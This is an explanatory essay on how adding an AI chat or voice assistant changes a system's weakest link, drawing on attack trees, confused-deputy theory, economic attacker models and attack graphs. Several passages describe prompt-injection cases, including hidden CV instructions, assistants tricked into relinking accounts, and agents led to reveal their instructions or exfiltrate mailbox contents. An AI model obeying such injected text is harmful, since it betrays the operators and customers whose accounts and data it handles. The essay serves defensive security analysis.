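# How adding a conversational AI channel changes the weakest link of a defended system

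## What a defended system is and what a conversational AI channel adds to it

A conversational AI channel is a chat window, phone line or messaging service in which a language model interprets requests in ordinary language and answers or acts on them. Companies increasingly let customers manage their accounts through such channels. Meta (2026) put an AI support assistant into Facebook and Instagram to resolve account problems "from start to finish", and Meta's *Customer support* page lists password resets among the assistant's tasks. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that, in the same spring, thieves took over Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to link the accounts to a new email address. But thieves had ways into accounts long before AI assistants arrived, so the effect of a new channel depends on the system it is added to.

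An account at an online shop, for example, holds a saved payment card, a home address and a list of orders. These are the asset, the thing an attacker wants. Controls are whatever stands between the attacker and the asset: the password, the one-time code sent to the customer's phone, the questions a clerk asks a caller, and the software that flags odd purchases. The asset and controls together make up the defended system. A channel is a way for people to reach that system and ask it to act, and this shop has three: a login page, a phone line with human clerks, and a chat window with a language model behind it. A route is a sequence of steps that takes an attacker from outside to the asset. In one route through the phone line, the attacker finds out the customer's date of birth, calls the shop, answers the clerk's questions, has the clerk change the email address and switch off the one-time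 code, then collects the password-reset link.

### Steps in series and routes in parallel

The login page requires a password and a one-time code. These steps are in series, so a thief with only the password cannot get through. The login page is in parallel with the phone line and the chat window, so a thief needs to get past only one of the three.

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, drew this distinction as a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root. An attacker must complete every step under an AND node, so the node costs the sum of its children. The steps under an OR node are alternatives, so the node costs as much as its cheapest child. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only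 to $60,000, because another method is then cheapest.

Invented prices illustrate this for the shop. A password from a leaked list costs 20 and intercepting the one-time code costs 300, so the login route costs 320. The customer's personal details cost 30 and phoning until a clerk gives way costs 50, so the phone route costs 80. The cheapest way into the account therefore costs 80, and it would still cost 80 if the shop doubled the cost of intercepting the code.

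A system is as strong as its weakest link because, as the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains, attackers look over the possible angles and take the easiest. Someone breaking a chain can likewise pick any link. The weakest link of a defended system is therefore a whole route, the one that needs the fewest resources or succeeds most often, so a weak control with a strong one behind it may not be the weakest link.

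Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, applied similar logic to real accounts, using a survey of 185 Google and Apple users. They rated a password low, a texted code medium and a security key high. An account that requires two proofs together gets the higher of their ratings, so adding a second factor (proof of identity beyond the password) can raise its score. If the account also accepts a weaker proof for recovery, the score can fall again, because the lower rating counts when either proof is enough. Their model of Apple accounts left out recovery through customer service because the graphs they used cannot easily express it. A conversation with someone who can reset the account is the kind of route that an AI channel offers, so the model omits a route that matters here.

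Hoepman's *The Weakest Link Fallacy* makes a well-known objection to the weakest-link saying, which is that engineers do not build well-designed systems as chains. An aeroplane can land with one engine out, and a bridge survives a broken screw. A house may have a burglar alarm as well as locks on every door and window, so a thief who breaks a lock still has to deal with the alarm. The issuer of an electronic purse on a smart card can compare its own records with what the card spends, spot a forged balance and blacklist the card, which limits how long the fraud can last.

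Hoepman is right about controls in series. The alarm makes every way into the house harder because it stands behind all of them. The doors themselves are still only as secure as the weakest one, which is consistent with Hoepman's own account, where a thief has to beat only the "weakest lock" and then the alarm. The objection does show that we should check whether someone who enters through a new door still has to get past the alarm. Suppose the shop's monitoring software watches for logins from unfamiliar devices. If the chat assistant changes email addresses through a separate program, the monitoring software won't detect the change.

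Security engineers called this an *Unprotected Alternate Channel* long before chatbots. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines it as a channel that is less protected than the product's primary channel. A related entry, *CWE-288*, includes the case of a product that locks people out after too many wrong password guesses on the screen but lets them keep guessing through its programming interface.

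### Inside the AI channel

At the centre of the chat window is a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own it can change nothing in the shop's records. The shop, as operator, connects it to the following parts:

- **Instructions.** A text that the shop's software places before every conversation, with the assistant's duties and limits.
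- **Retrieved documents.** Whatever the software looks up and adds to the text: help articles, order records, product reviews, earlier emails.
- **Tools.** Functions the model can call, such as looking up an order or sending a password-reset link.
- **Credentials.** The keys or service accounts with which the tools run. The shop's database checks these before it releases or changes a record.

A voice agent uses speech recognition for input and speech synthesis for output. Zhang notes in *For Prompt Injection, Press 1* that the model between them is the same kind that a text agent uses.

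When somebody asks in the chat for order 1042 to go to a new address, software joins the instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the new message into one text and passes it to the model. The model generates a structured request containing the name of a tool, the order number and the new address. An ordinary program receives this request, runs the tool under the shop's credentials and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes a reply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the decisive moment, because that is when a plan in words turns into an effect on another system. It also distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether that person may do this particular thing. For example, a customer who has proved their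 identity still has no right to redirect a neighbour's parcel.

The shop could rely on its login page to establish identity by opening the chat only to customers who have signed in. But that would exclude customers who are locked out, who are among those who most need support. The shop can instead have the model check identity. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test environment that simulates customer service, instructs a retail agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. *τ-Voice* (2026) applies the same rule to spoken conversations. The banking-style instructions in *τ-Knowledge* (2026) are stricter and require two correct answers out of date of birth, email, phone number and address. These rules are for simulations, but they illustrate a design in which the control is a sentence in the model's instructions and works only as far as the model follows it. The details it relies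 on are also weak evidence of identity, since anyone who has posted the customer a parcel knows their name and zip code.

Ordinary software can do the same job. *Secure Service Agents with Customer Verification* (Ozil, 2025) describes the version that Salesforce supplies with Agentforce, its product for building customer-service agents. The agent asks for an email address, and one action sends a code to it. A second action checks the code the user enters and, if it matches, sets a variable that marks the customer as verified. Filters block actions such as managing bookings until that variable is set. An attacker then needs access to the customer's mailbox as well as a persuasive message, which adds another step in series.

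Permission needs a separate check. According to Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions*, an action that an employee requests runs under that employee's identity, but an action that a customer requests through a service agent runs under the agent's identity, so the credentials alone don't identify the customer. Salesforce requires developers to pass the verified customer's ID to the action from the stored variable, never from what the user typed. In its example, the action fetches that customer's orders and searches only those for the order number in the message. Someone who types a stranger's order number gets nothing, even if they have persuaded the model to help.

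Common building kits do not give developers this second check by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes between limiting which tools a model can use and deciding whether a particular call, with its particular values, may go ahead. Its audit of the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit found that all three can limit the tools, but none checks by default whether a call's values are permitted. The kits can reject an account number in the wrong format, but a thief's correctly formatted account number would pass that check. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and Stripe may have further controls on its own servers.

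### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker may type it into the chat or plant it where the software will later read it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. At the shop, a product review or a delivery note could carry such a line, so an attacker can use the AI channel without opening the chat window.

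The title of that article refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command's structure before the visitor's input arrives, so the database engine can treat the input only as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over to language models because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser separate commands from data, and because training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Operators can put markers around untrusted text or attach a warning to it, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice that falls short of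 a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows that labels fall short because a text's style can outweigh its label. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the labels for five roles (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, passages in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 percent. The figure was still 85 percent when they relabelled the entire conversation as coming from the user. Attackers can exploit this because they control the style of what they write. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent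 where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove a limit that better training cannot remove. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the same token gives the same list whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and an ideal guesser must tell them apart using the model's internal numbers. The guesser errs with probability ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text look identical inside the model to 1 when they never overlap. Any overlap therefore leaves some error. Single tokens clearly overlap, because operators and strangers both write "the" and "you". The paper assumes that the deeper layers, where context has altered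 the numbers, also overlap, and the gardening experiment is evidence that this assumption is reasonable. The proof also relies on the fact that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces tool calls, and on the impossibility of training on every way of encoding a message. The theorem rules out a guarantee that a model will resist every attack, but a model could still resist nearly all of them, and the theorem does not apply to a permission check outside the model.

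### The confused deputy

What an attacker gains from a successful injection depends on the authority the tools run with. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of this problem. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

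No line of the code was wrong, and Hardy traces the error to the point when the compiler received its special permission. From then on, the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. Hardy favoured fixing this with a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler could write only with the user's authority. The verified customer ID in Salesforce's order example has a similar effect, because it ties the action to what that customer may see.

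*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the AI version of the confused deputy in the same terms, as an agent that uses its own access to a resource on behalf of a user who has no right to it. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an assistant for everyone's salary, and the assistant, which has access, supplies it. The request contains no trick or hidden text, so a confused deputy can arise without prompt injection. Injection makes the problem worse by letting people who aren't users give the agent instructions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

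The clerk on the shop's phone line is also a deputy, who can access every account and whose caller may be lying. So it makes little sense to judge the chat window by whether anyone can fool it.

### Addition, replacement and consolidation

The shop can add the AI channel in three ways. In an addition, it opens the chat and leaves the login page and phone line unchanged. In a replacement, it closes an older channel, such as the phone line, and the chat takes over. In a consolidation, it sends requests from all its channels through one shared check, such as a one-time code before any change of email address. For alternate channels, MITRE likewise advises routing all access through a single point and checking permission every time.

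In each case, what matters is whether the attacker's best route becomes easier or harder than before. At the shop, that route is the phone line, which costs an attacker 80, compared with 320 for the login page. Adding a chat route that costs 200 leaves the lowest cost at 80, but replacing the phone line with it raises the lowest cost to 200. A chat route that costs 40 lowers it to 40 in both cases. If every route also has to pass the one-time code, which costs 300, that chat route costs 340, and the login page, still at 320, becomes the weakest link.

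## Economic models of how an attacker chooses a route

We can identify the shop's weakest link from its prices only if attackers compare routes and take the cheapest. Economists began studying such problems with shared defences such as dikes. If each landowner on an island maintains one stretch of dike, the island floods at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed such cases in 1983, and Varian (2004) applied the analysis to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Varian compared three ways separate efforts can combine into protection. Under total effort, protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when many people test a program for flaws. Under best shot it depends only on the greatest effort, and under weakest link only on the smallest, as when one careless programmer leaves a hole in a product that everyone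 else wrote carefully.

*The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) summarises Varian's result that as more people join, a total-effort system becomes more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. The paper concludes that software companies should hire more testers, and fewer but more competent programmers. Adding a channel is like adding a programmer, because either one creates another opportunity for a single mistake to let an attacker in.

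### Weakest links and weakest targets

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, separated two situations that people often run together. Each player in their model has wealth M, faces an attack with probability p and stands to lose L. The player chooses a level of protection e and a level of self-insurance s, such as backups, both between 0 and 1. The expected payoff is

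U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

where b and c are the prices of protection and insurance, and H is the protection that results from everybody's choices. In the weakest-link game, H is the lowest e that anyone has chosen, and all players suffer from it alike. In the weakest-target game, the attacker compromises only the player with the lowest e, so H is 0 for that player and 1 for the rest.

In a weakest-link game, nobody gains by protecting more than the least careful player, so everyone settles at the same level, which may be far too low. A high level is also hard to sustain in a large group. If each player has a 1 percent chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is about 10 percent among 10 players and 63 percent among 100. In a weakest-target game, each player wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected player, who in turn wants to overtake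 the others, so they never settle on fixed levels. But if full protection reliably stops the attack and costs no more than insurance, everyone can settle at full protection.

An AI channel can make a company both a weakest link and a weakest target. All of a shop's channels lead to the same accounts, so a lax chat assistant exposes even customers who never use it. A thief who would be content with any shop's customers looks for the weakest target, so a shop whose assistant is easier to fool than its competitors' attracts the attacks while the competitors go unharmed. *Blue versus Red* (Fultz and Grossklags, 2009) adds an attacker who decides how many targets to attack and how hard. When one breach harms everybody, this attacker goes after all the targets or none. In the weakest-target game where protection works, the attacker picks fewer targets and hits them harder.

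These games have many players with separate budgets. A company that controls all its channels does not have to guess what other players will do, but departments that each run one channel may have to guess about each other.

### Why an added route cannot raise the minimum

Let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be the attacker's costs along n routes. If the attacker takes the cheapest route, the security of the system is S = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ). Adding a route with cost c changes this to min(S, c), which is lower than S if c < S and equal to S otherwise. So if the shop adds a chat assistant and leaves its phone line unchanged, the accounts cannot become harder to steal, however well the assistant is built.

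This argument assumes that every old route stays open, so it does not apply when the AI channel replaces one. Even then, closing the old route raises the attacker's minimum cost only if that route was the cheapest and is fully closed. A phone line that still takes emergency calls, for example, is still open to attackers.

The model also treats the routes as separate. If the chat assistant requires the same one-time code as the login page, it cannot lower the minimum cost of an attack, however easily it is fooled, because intercepting the code costs more than the whole phone route. The minimum rises only if phone callers have to enter the code too, as in a consolidation. When routes share many steps, listing a separate cost for each route is not enough, so analysts look for the minimum cut, the smallest set of steps that, if blocked, would close every route.

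A further assumption is that attackers know the costs. Suppose a thief knows that one of the shop's channels is weak, but not which one, and that probing a channel costs 30. With two channels, the thief probes 1.5 on average before finding the weak one, and with three channels, 2. Adding a strong chat assistant therefore raises the average cost of the search from 45 to 60. This gain is small, and it lasts only until thieves learn from one another which channel is weak. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) also points out that a thief who finds a flaw in a packaged product can use it against every organisation that installed it. The thief therefore compares the cost of the search with the takings from all of them. A shop that buys its assistant from a large supplier may thus face attackers who would never have searched for a flaw in that shop alone.

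Finally, the argument holds the chance of detection fixed. Schechter and Smith calculated what a flaw is worth to a thief who robs one victim after another. Let ℓ be the loot, P_f the chance that an attempt fails, P_c the chance of a conviction and F the fine. Each theft then brings in (1 − P_f)ℓ − P_cF on average. If each theft also has a probability P_d of exposing the flaw, after which the victims repair it, the thief can expect 1/P_d thefts in total. The flaw is therefore worth

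E = [(1 − P_f)ℓ − P_cF] / P_d

With loot of 1,000, a success rate of one half and an expected fine of 100, each theft is worth 400 on average. If one theft in ten exposes the flaw, the flaw is worth 4,000 in total. If one in five does, that value falls to 2,000, even though no single theft has become harder. Fultz and Grossklags describe a more extreme case, in which the expected fine exceeds the possible gain and the attacker does not attack, whatever the defences.

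A chat assistant could improve detection because it can keep a searchable record of every request. But if the shop uses the record only to catch thieves in the chat, the phone route remains just as profitable. The assistant helps here only if its records help the shop detect attacks by phone, the route thieves already prefer, for example by showing that someone asked about an account an hour before phoning to change its email address.

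### What a route costs when there are many victims

Weakest-link reasoning seems to predict far more harm than people suffer. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) observes that most internet users appear unharmed each year, although many have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It argues that this is because attackers who work on a large scale have to make a profit on average. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

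Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* states the condition for a profitable attack as E{G} > C. The average gain, counting failed attacks, must exceed the cost, which includes finding victims and turning access into money. Profit therefore depends heavily on how C grows with the number of victims. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with spam. Herley classes labour-intensive social engineering, in which the attacker deceives people one at a time, as non-scalable.

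On the shop's phone route, the thief has to research each customer and persuade a clerk each time. A trick that works on the chat assistant, however, may work on the next account with hardly any extra effort. Suppose the phone route costs 80 per account, while the chat route costs 20,000 to discover and then 1 per account. A thief who wants 100 accounts would pay 8,000 by phone and 20,100 by chat, so the phone is the weakest link. For a thief who wants 1,000, the weakest link is the chat, which would cost 21,000 compared with 80,000 by phone. The chat route is cheaper overall for 254 accounts or more. Giving each route a single price, as the shop example has done so far, hides this difference and could lead the shop to judge the chat safe because nobody would go to such trouble for one account.

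Cheap attempts also loosen another of Herley's constraints, the difficulty of telling profitable victims from unprofitable ones. If one account in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 has to pay off, the attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable accounts as among the rest, and few signs are that good. If attempts become so cheap that only one in 2,000 has to pay off, a sign that is five times as common is enough.

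For thieves who break into bank accounts, however, the hard part may be getting the money out. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley argues that the supply of mules, rather than the supply of passwords, limits this kind of theft. Every route into an account leads to the same cash-out step, so an easier way in adds little when thieves already hold more passwords than they can use. This limit doesn't protect targets where access itself is what the attacker wants, such as a file of customer records or a celebrity's account.

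### The iterated weakest-link model

So far the defender has stood still. In practice a company repairs the link that attackers exploit, and the attackers move to the next one, as payment-card fraudsters did when British banks introduced PINs. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a model of this cycle, which they first presented in 2009. It uses the following quantities:

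- a is the value of the asset, and r is the return it earns in each round;
- n is the number of threats, and x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the attacker's costs of carrying them out, from cheapest to dearest;
- z is the share of the asset's value that a successful attack takes;
- k is the number of threats that the defender blocks;
- ρ (rho) is the interdependence of the defences, meaning the extra cost that each pair of them creates;
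- σ (sigma) is the defender's uncertainty about the attack costs.

In each round the defender decides which threats to block. The attacker, who knows all the costs, then finds the cheapest threat still open and carries it out if it pays, which is the case when x ≤ za. Each defence costs 1 by itself, so blocking k threats costs

k + ρ × k(k − 1)/2

The second term counts pairs of controls and is positive when controls interfere with each other. For example, a stricter login page sends more customers to the phone line, which then needs more checks. This term makes each defence cost more than the one before.

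Böhme and Moore's main example has an asset worth 1,000 (in thousands of dollars) that earns 5 percent, or 50, per round. A successful attack takes 2.5 percent, or 25. The cheapest of the 25 threats costs the attacker 15, the next 16, and so on, and ρ is 0.1. If an attacker who only breaks even still attacks, the 11 threats that cost between 15 and 25 are worth carrying out. A defender who knows these costs exactly can block all 11 for 11 + 0.1 × 55 = 16.5, which leaves 33.5 of the 50. Accepting the attacks leaves 25. Blocking only ten of the 11 is the worst choice, because the defender pays for ten defenses and still loses 25 to the remaining threat.

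### An AI channel in the worked example

Böhme and Moore did not consider AI channels, so the following extension of their example is not a result of theirs. Let the company add a chat assistant that opens one more route, and let that route cost the attacker 25 or less. The company now has 12 threats to block. The twelfth defence costs 2.1, made up of 1 for the defence itself and 0.1 for each of the 11 controls it has to work alongside. The total rises to 18.6. Further channels of the same kind have these effects:

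| Routes worth attacking | Cost of blocking all of them | Left per round if the company defends | Left per round if it accepts attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (no AI channel) | 16.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| 12 | 18.6 | 31.4 | 25 |
| 13 | 20.8 | 29.2 | 25 |
| 14 | 23.1 | 26.9 | 25 |
| 15 | 25.5 | 24.5 | 25 |

The company can afford three additions, each costing slightly more than the last. With the fourth, defending costs the company more than an attack does, so it is better off dropping all 15 defences, including the 11 it could easily afford before. A small addition can therefore lead the company to stop protecting other parts of the system, which the minimum-cost argument alone would not show.

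The number of channels the company can absorb depends heavily on ρ. If defences do not interfere with each other, ρ is 0 and the company can absorb 13 additional channels. If ρ is 0.2, the original 11 defences cost 22 and a twelfth brings the total to 25.2, so the company cannot absorb even one AI channel. Nobody has measured ρ for a real company with a chat assistant, and the figure of three applies only to this example. The direction of the effect is more robust, because it requires only that each further defence costs something and that the attacker needs just one open route.

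The other two kinds of deployment don't raise the company's costs. If the assistant replaces a channel that was also worth attacking, the company still faces 11 threats and pays 16.5. If the assistant sends requests through a shared check that replaces three of the 12 defences and costs as much as one, the company has ten defences and pays 14.5, less than it paid before adding the assistant.

### When waiting for an attack is rational

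A company rarely knows what it would cost someone to fool its new assistant. Böhme and Moore represent such ignorance by letting the true attack costs scatter around the defender's estimates with a standard deviation of σ. When σ is 1, the defender is typically wrong by about one step in the ranking and may block the third threat when the fourth is in fact cheaper. They compared a defender who must choose all defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack:

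| Uncertainty σ | Defences, single choice | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences, more allowed later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can choose only once buys a spare defence when there is a little uncertainty, but gives up when there is a lot, because even a large set of defences would probably miss a cheap threat. A defender who can add more later starts with fewer defences and learns from attacks which links are weak. At σ = 1, this second defender suffers more attacks but earns a 52.8 percent return on security spending, compared with 31.2 percent for the first, because less money goes on threats that would never have materialised. A company that launches an assistant with modest defences and repairs whatever breaks may therefore be acting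 rationally.

Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016) set out the conditions for this in *The Days Before Zero Day*. The defender must be able to react later and must be uncertain which threats attackers can exploit most easily. Successful attacks must not be catastrophic, and upgrading the defences must not involve large sunk costs. An AI assistant meets some of these conditions better than others. A company can usually remove one of the assistant's tools within hours. But it cannot easily go back if it has closed its phone line and dismissed the clerks, and it cannot undo a leak of a customer's private messages.

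Heitzenrater and colleagues extend the model to the period before launch, when design reviews, code reviews and security tests can reduce σ and raise the attacker's costs. They cite estimates that correcting a fault in a running system costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as correcting it while developers are still writing the requirements. This favours acting early on design flaws, such as an assistant whose tools can reach every customer's account, and leaving flaws in details until later.

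### How well the assumptions fit an AI channel

In the model, a defence stops its threat completely. Instructions and filters meant to control a language model's behaviour usually stop only some attempts, and the proof by Pant and colleagues rules out a guarantee that the language model will resist them all. Partial defences can still deter a thief who has to make a profit. If a success brings in 25 and each attempt costs x, attacking loses money once the success rate falls below x/25. A defence that lets half the attempts through is therefore enough if each attempt costs 15, but if each costs 1, the success rate has to fall below 4 percent. The same filter may thus deter people who have to do hours of work per attempt but fail against those who can send thousands of messages from a script.

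Böhme and Moore's attacker also makes no mistakes about costs. This simplification remains common. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), for example, tests how well language models choose defences by comparing their choices with the exact solution of a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker then makes the best reply. Real attackers have to discover what works, and Fultz and Grossklags acknowledge that their model leaves out the cost of research and reconnaissance. Slow discovery gives a new channel some protection at first, but it also undermines the case for waiting, which depends on attackers revealing the weakest link promptly. If a company's assistant has gone three months without an attack, it may be strong or may simply not have been examined yet.

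The repairs may not last either. In the model, the defender can close a link permanently. This assumption suits a permission check in ordinary software or the removal of a tool, but it fits poorly when the repair is another sentence in the assistant's instructions, because an attacker can rephrase the request and try the same link again. In the model's terms, the company has then paid for a defence without reducing the number of open threats.

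### Who bears the loss

In all the calculations above, the company that chooses the defences bears the whole loss. Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers. For example, American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear the consequences. In their account, British bank staff became careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

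The iterated model can show how this affects the decision to open an AI channel. Without the assistant, blocking all 11 threats costs 16.5 and prevents a loss of 25, so a company gains by defending if it bears more than 66 percent of the loss. The assistant adds a twelfth threat, which raises the cost to 18.6 and the threshold to 74.4 percent. A company that bears 70 percent of the loss, while its customers bear the rest in lost money and time, blocks everything without the assistant. With the assistant, it does better to stop defending and accept its share of the loss, 17.5. That is 1 more than it paid before, so the company gains from opening the channel if the assistant saves more than 1 per round in clerks' wages. Its customers, who previously lost nothing, now lose 7.5 per round.

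Böhme and Moore caution that their model counts the defender's private costs and ignores what insecurity costs everyone else. Anderson and Moore report a long-standing view among legal theorists that liability should fall on the party best able to manage the risk. The company can inspect the assistant's tools and decide what it may change, but customers can do neither. If the company in the example had to refund its customers in full, it would still block every route after opening the channel. It would open the channel only if the assistant saved more than the 2.1 that the extra defence costs.

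## Attack graphs: calculating what one more route does

The economic models priced each route separately, but at the shop several routes share steps. A thief who gets either a clerk or the chat assistant to change the email address on an account can then collect the password-reset link. An attack graph shows each step once, with what it requires and what it makes possible. Analysts can use the graph to work out which routes a new channel opens and which steps those routes share.

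### Building a graph from facts and rules

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes a program that builds such graphs automatically. It starts with facts about a network: which programs run on which machines, which machines can connect to each other, and which known flaws a scanner has found. It then applies rules to derive new facts. For example, if an attacker can reach a program over the network, and that program has a flaw that lets an outsider take it over, then the attacker can run any code on the machine with the program's privileges. Each new fact may satisfy the conditions of another rule, so MulVAL applies the rules until nothing new follows. It then lists any access that the organisation's policy does not permit.

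In one example, the attacker uses a flaw to take over a web server. The web server is allowed to connect to a file server, which has a flaw of its own. The employees' workstations load their programs from the file server, so the attacker replaces one of those programs and waits for somebody to run it. The attacker can then read the project plans on a workstation, even though the workstation itself has no flaw.

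Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users. The scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but only one gave outsiders a route to the users' files. The administrators fixed that one. Only trusted users could exploit the other three, so the administrators could leave them and avoid restarting the machines.

MulVAL assumes that attackers never lose access they have gained, so adding a machine or connection can expand what an attacker can reach but never reduce it. This is the logical counterpart of the minimum-cost argument. In the model, a defence works by removing a fact, such as a permitted connection.

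The analyst can also use the program to test the effect of flaws that nobody has found yet, by adding an imaginary flaw and running the rules again. For a network of 1,000 machines and 20 kinds of program, trying every imaginary flaw one at a time took 12 seconds, and trying every pair took 273 seconds.

This kind of question suits an AI channel because the shop can assume that an attacker controls whatever the model writes, then work out what follows. Three facts describe the shop's chat: anyone can open it, the model can call the tool that changes email addresses, and nothing outside the model checks whose account the tool changes. Under one rule, anyone who controls the model can therefore change the address on any account. Under another, anyone who controls the address can collect the reset link. Together, these rules give the attacker a route to any account. If a program outside the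 model checks the customer's identity, the third fact is no longer true and the route disappears from the graph, even though the model is as easy to fool as before.

### Adding AI agents to the graph

*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) still uses MulVAL to draw its conclusions, but MulVAL's original rules deal with flaws in ordinary programs. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended them to applications in which several AI agents work together. The new facts record which agent takes the user's input, which one produces the final output, which agents pass data to each other, which language model each agent runs on and which protections are missing. One new rule classifies an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes user input, runs on a model with a known weakness to prompt injection and has no input filter. Other rules model how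 the attack spreads from one agent to the next.

The rules need a list of known weaknesses, but no standard catalogue existed for particular language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. It had 44 records on 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. Each record lists the attack, the model version, the technique and, if the source reports it, the attack success rate. A company whose assistant runs on a model that is not in the database has to test the model or use another model's record.

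ATAG scores an agent by multiplying its attack success rate by the number of its interactions with other agents, a proxy for the damage it could do. An agent with five interactions and a success rate of 64 percent scores 3.2. This proxy suits a chain of agents better than it suits the shop, where an assistant that works alone would score zero even if it could reset every customer's password. To score a whole route, ATAG multiplies the scores of the conditions that a step needs, and takes the highest score where several steps lead to the same goal.

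The team tried ATAG on two applications. In a trip planner, one agent chooses a city, a second researches it and a third writes an itinerary. The attacker's instruction entered with the user's request and sent the research agent to a malicious website. Hidden text on that site then put a place chosen by the attacker into the itinerary. In an email responder, one agent assigns work to four others, which fetch messages, sort them, rank them and draft replies. Here the attacker only had to send emails. One email got the sorting agent to reveal its instructions in a reply. A later one got the drafting agent to search the mailbox for confidential messages and send back details of what it found.

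ATAG's graphs contained every step of both attacks. But the team wrote the rules to describe attacks it had staged itself, so the result shows that a graph can represent such attacks, but not whether it would find unforeseen ones. The rules also make some steps look more necessary than they are. In the email responder, the rule for stealing data requires that the attacker already has the agent's instructions. If the company blocked only that leak, the graph would show the data as safe, even though an attacker could guess the instructions and skip the step. The graph also shows a route as completely closed when there is a filter on the input, but real filters usually let some attempts through.

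### Scoring the routes into a healthcare assistant

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) analysed an assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, looks up medical records and uses external tools. They drew attack-defence trees, which add controls to Schneier's attack trees. The attacker's three possible goals were to interfere with medical procedures, leak records and block access to records.

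Nagaraja and Bahsi gave each step an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The score is a product of four ratings: how close the attacker has to get, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a legitimate user has to do something. Its maximum is 3.89. They took the ratings for each step from a published flaw of a similar kind. They used the highest score where the attacker has a choice of steps, because the attacker picks the easiest, and the lowest where the attacker needs all the steps. They then added 3.60 for the harm done, which gives an overall score out of 10.

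In the prompt-injection route, the attacker must get control of messages to the model, then inject an instruction. The attacker can get control in five ways. Malware on a user's device scores 3.89, a stolen login and a malicious user 2.84 each, intercepted traffic 2.22 and a stolen access key 2.07. The injection also scores 3.89, so the whole route does too, or 7.5 overall.

Most other routes have the same score. Of the 15 branches that Nagaraja and Bahsi scored, 13 came out at 7.5. They explain that they chose serious attacks that anyone can attempt over the internet, and that the rating scale has few steps. They advise using the scores mainly to compare defences. The scores therefore cannot tell a hospital which of the 13 branches is its weakest link, but they do give an order for the sets of defences against prompt injection:

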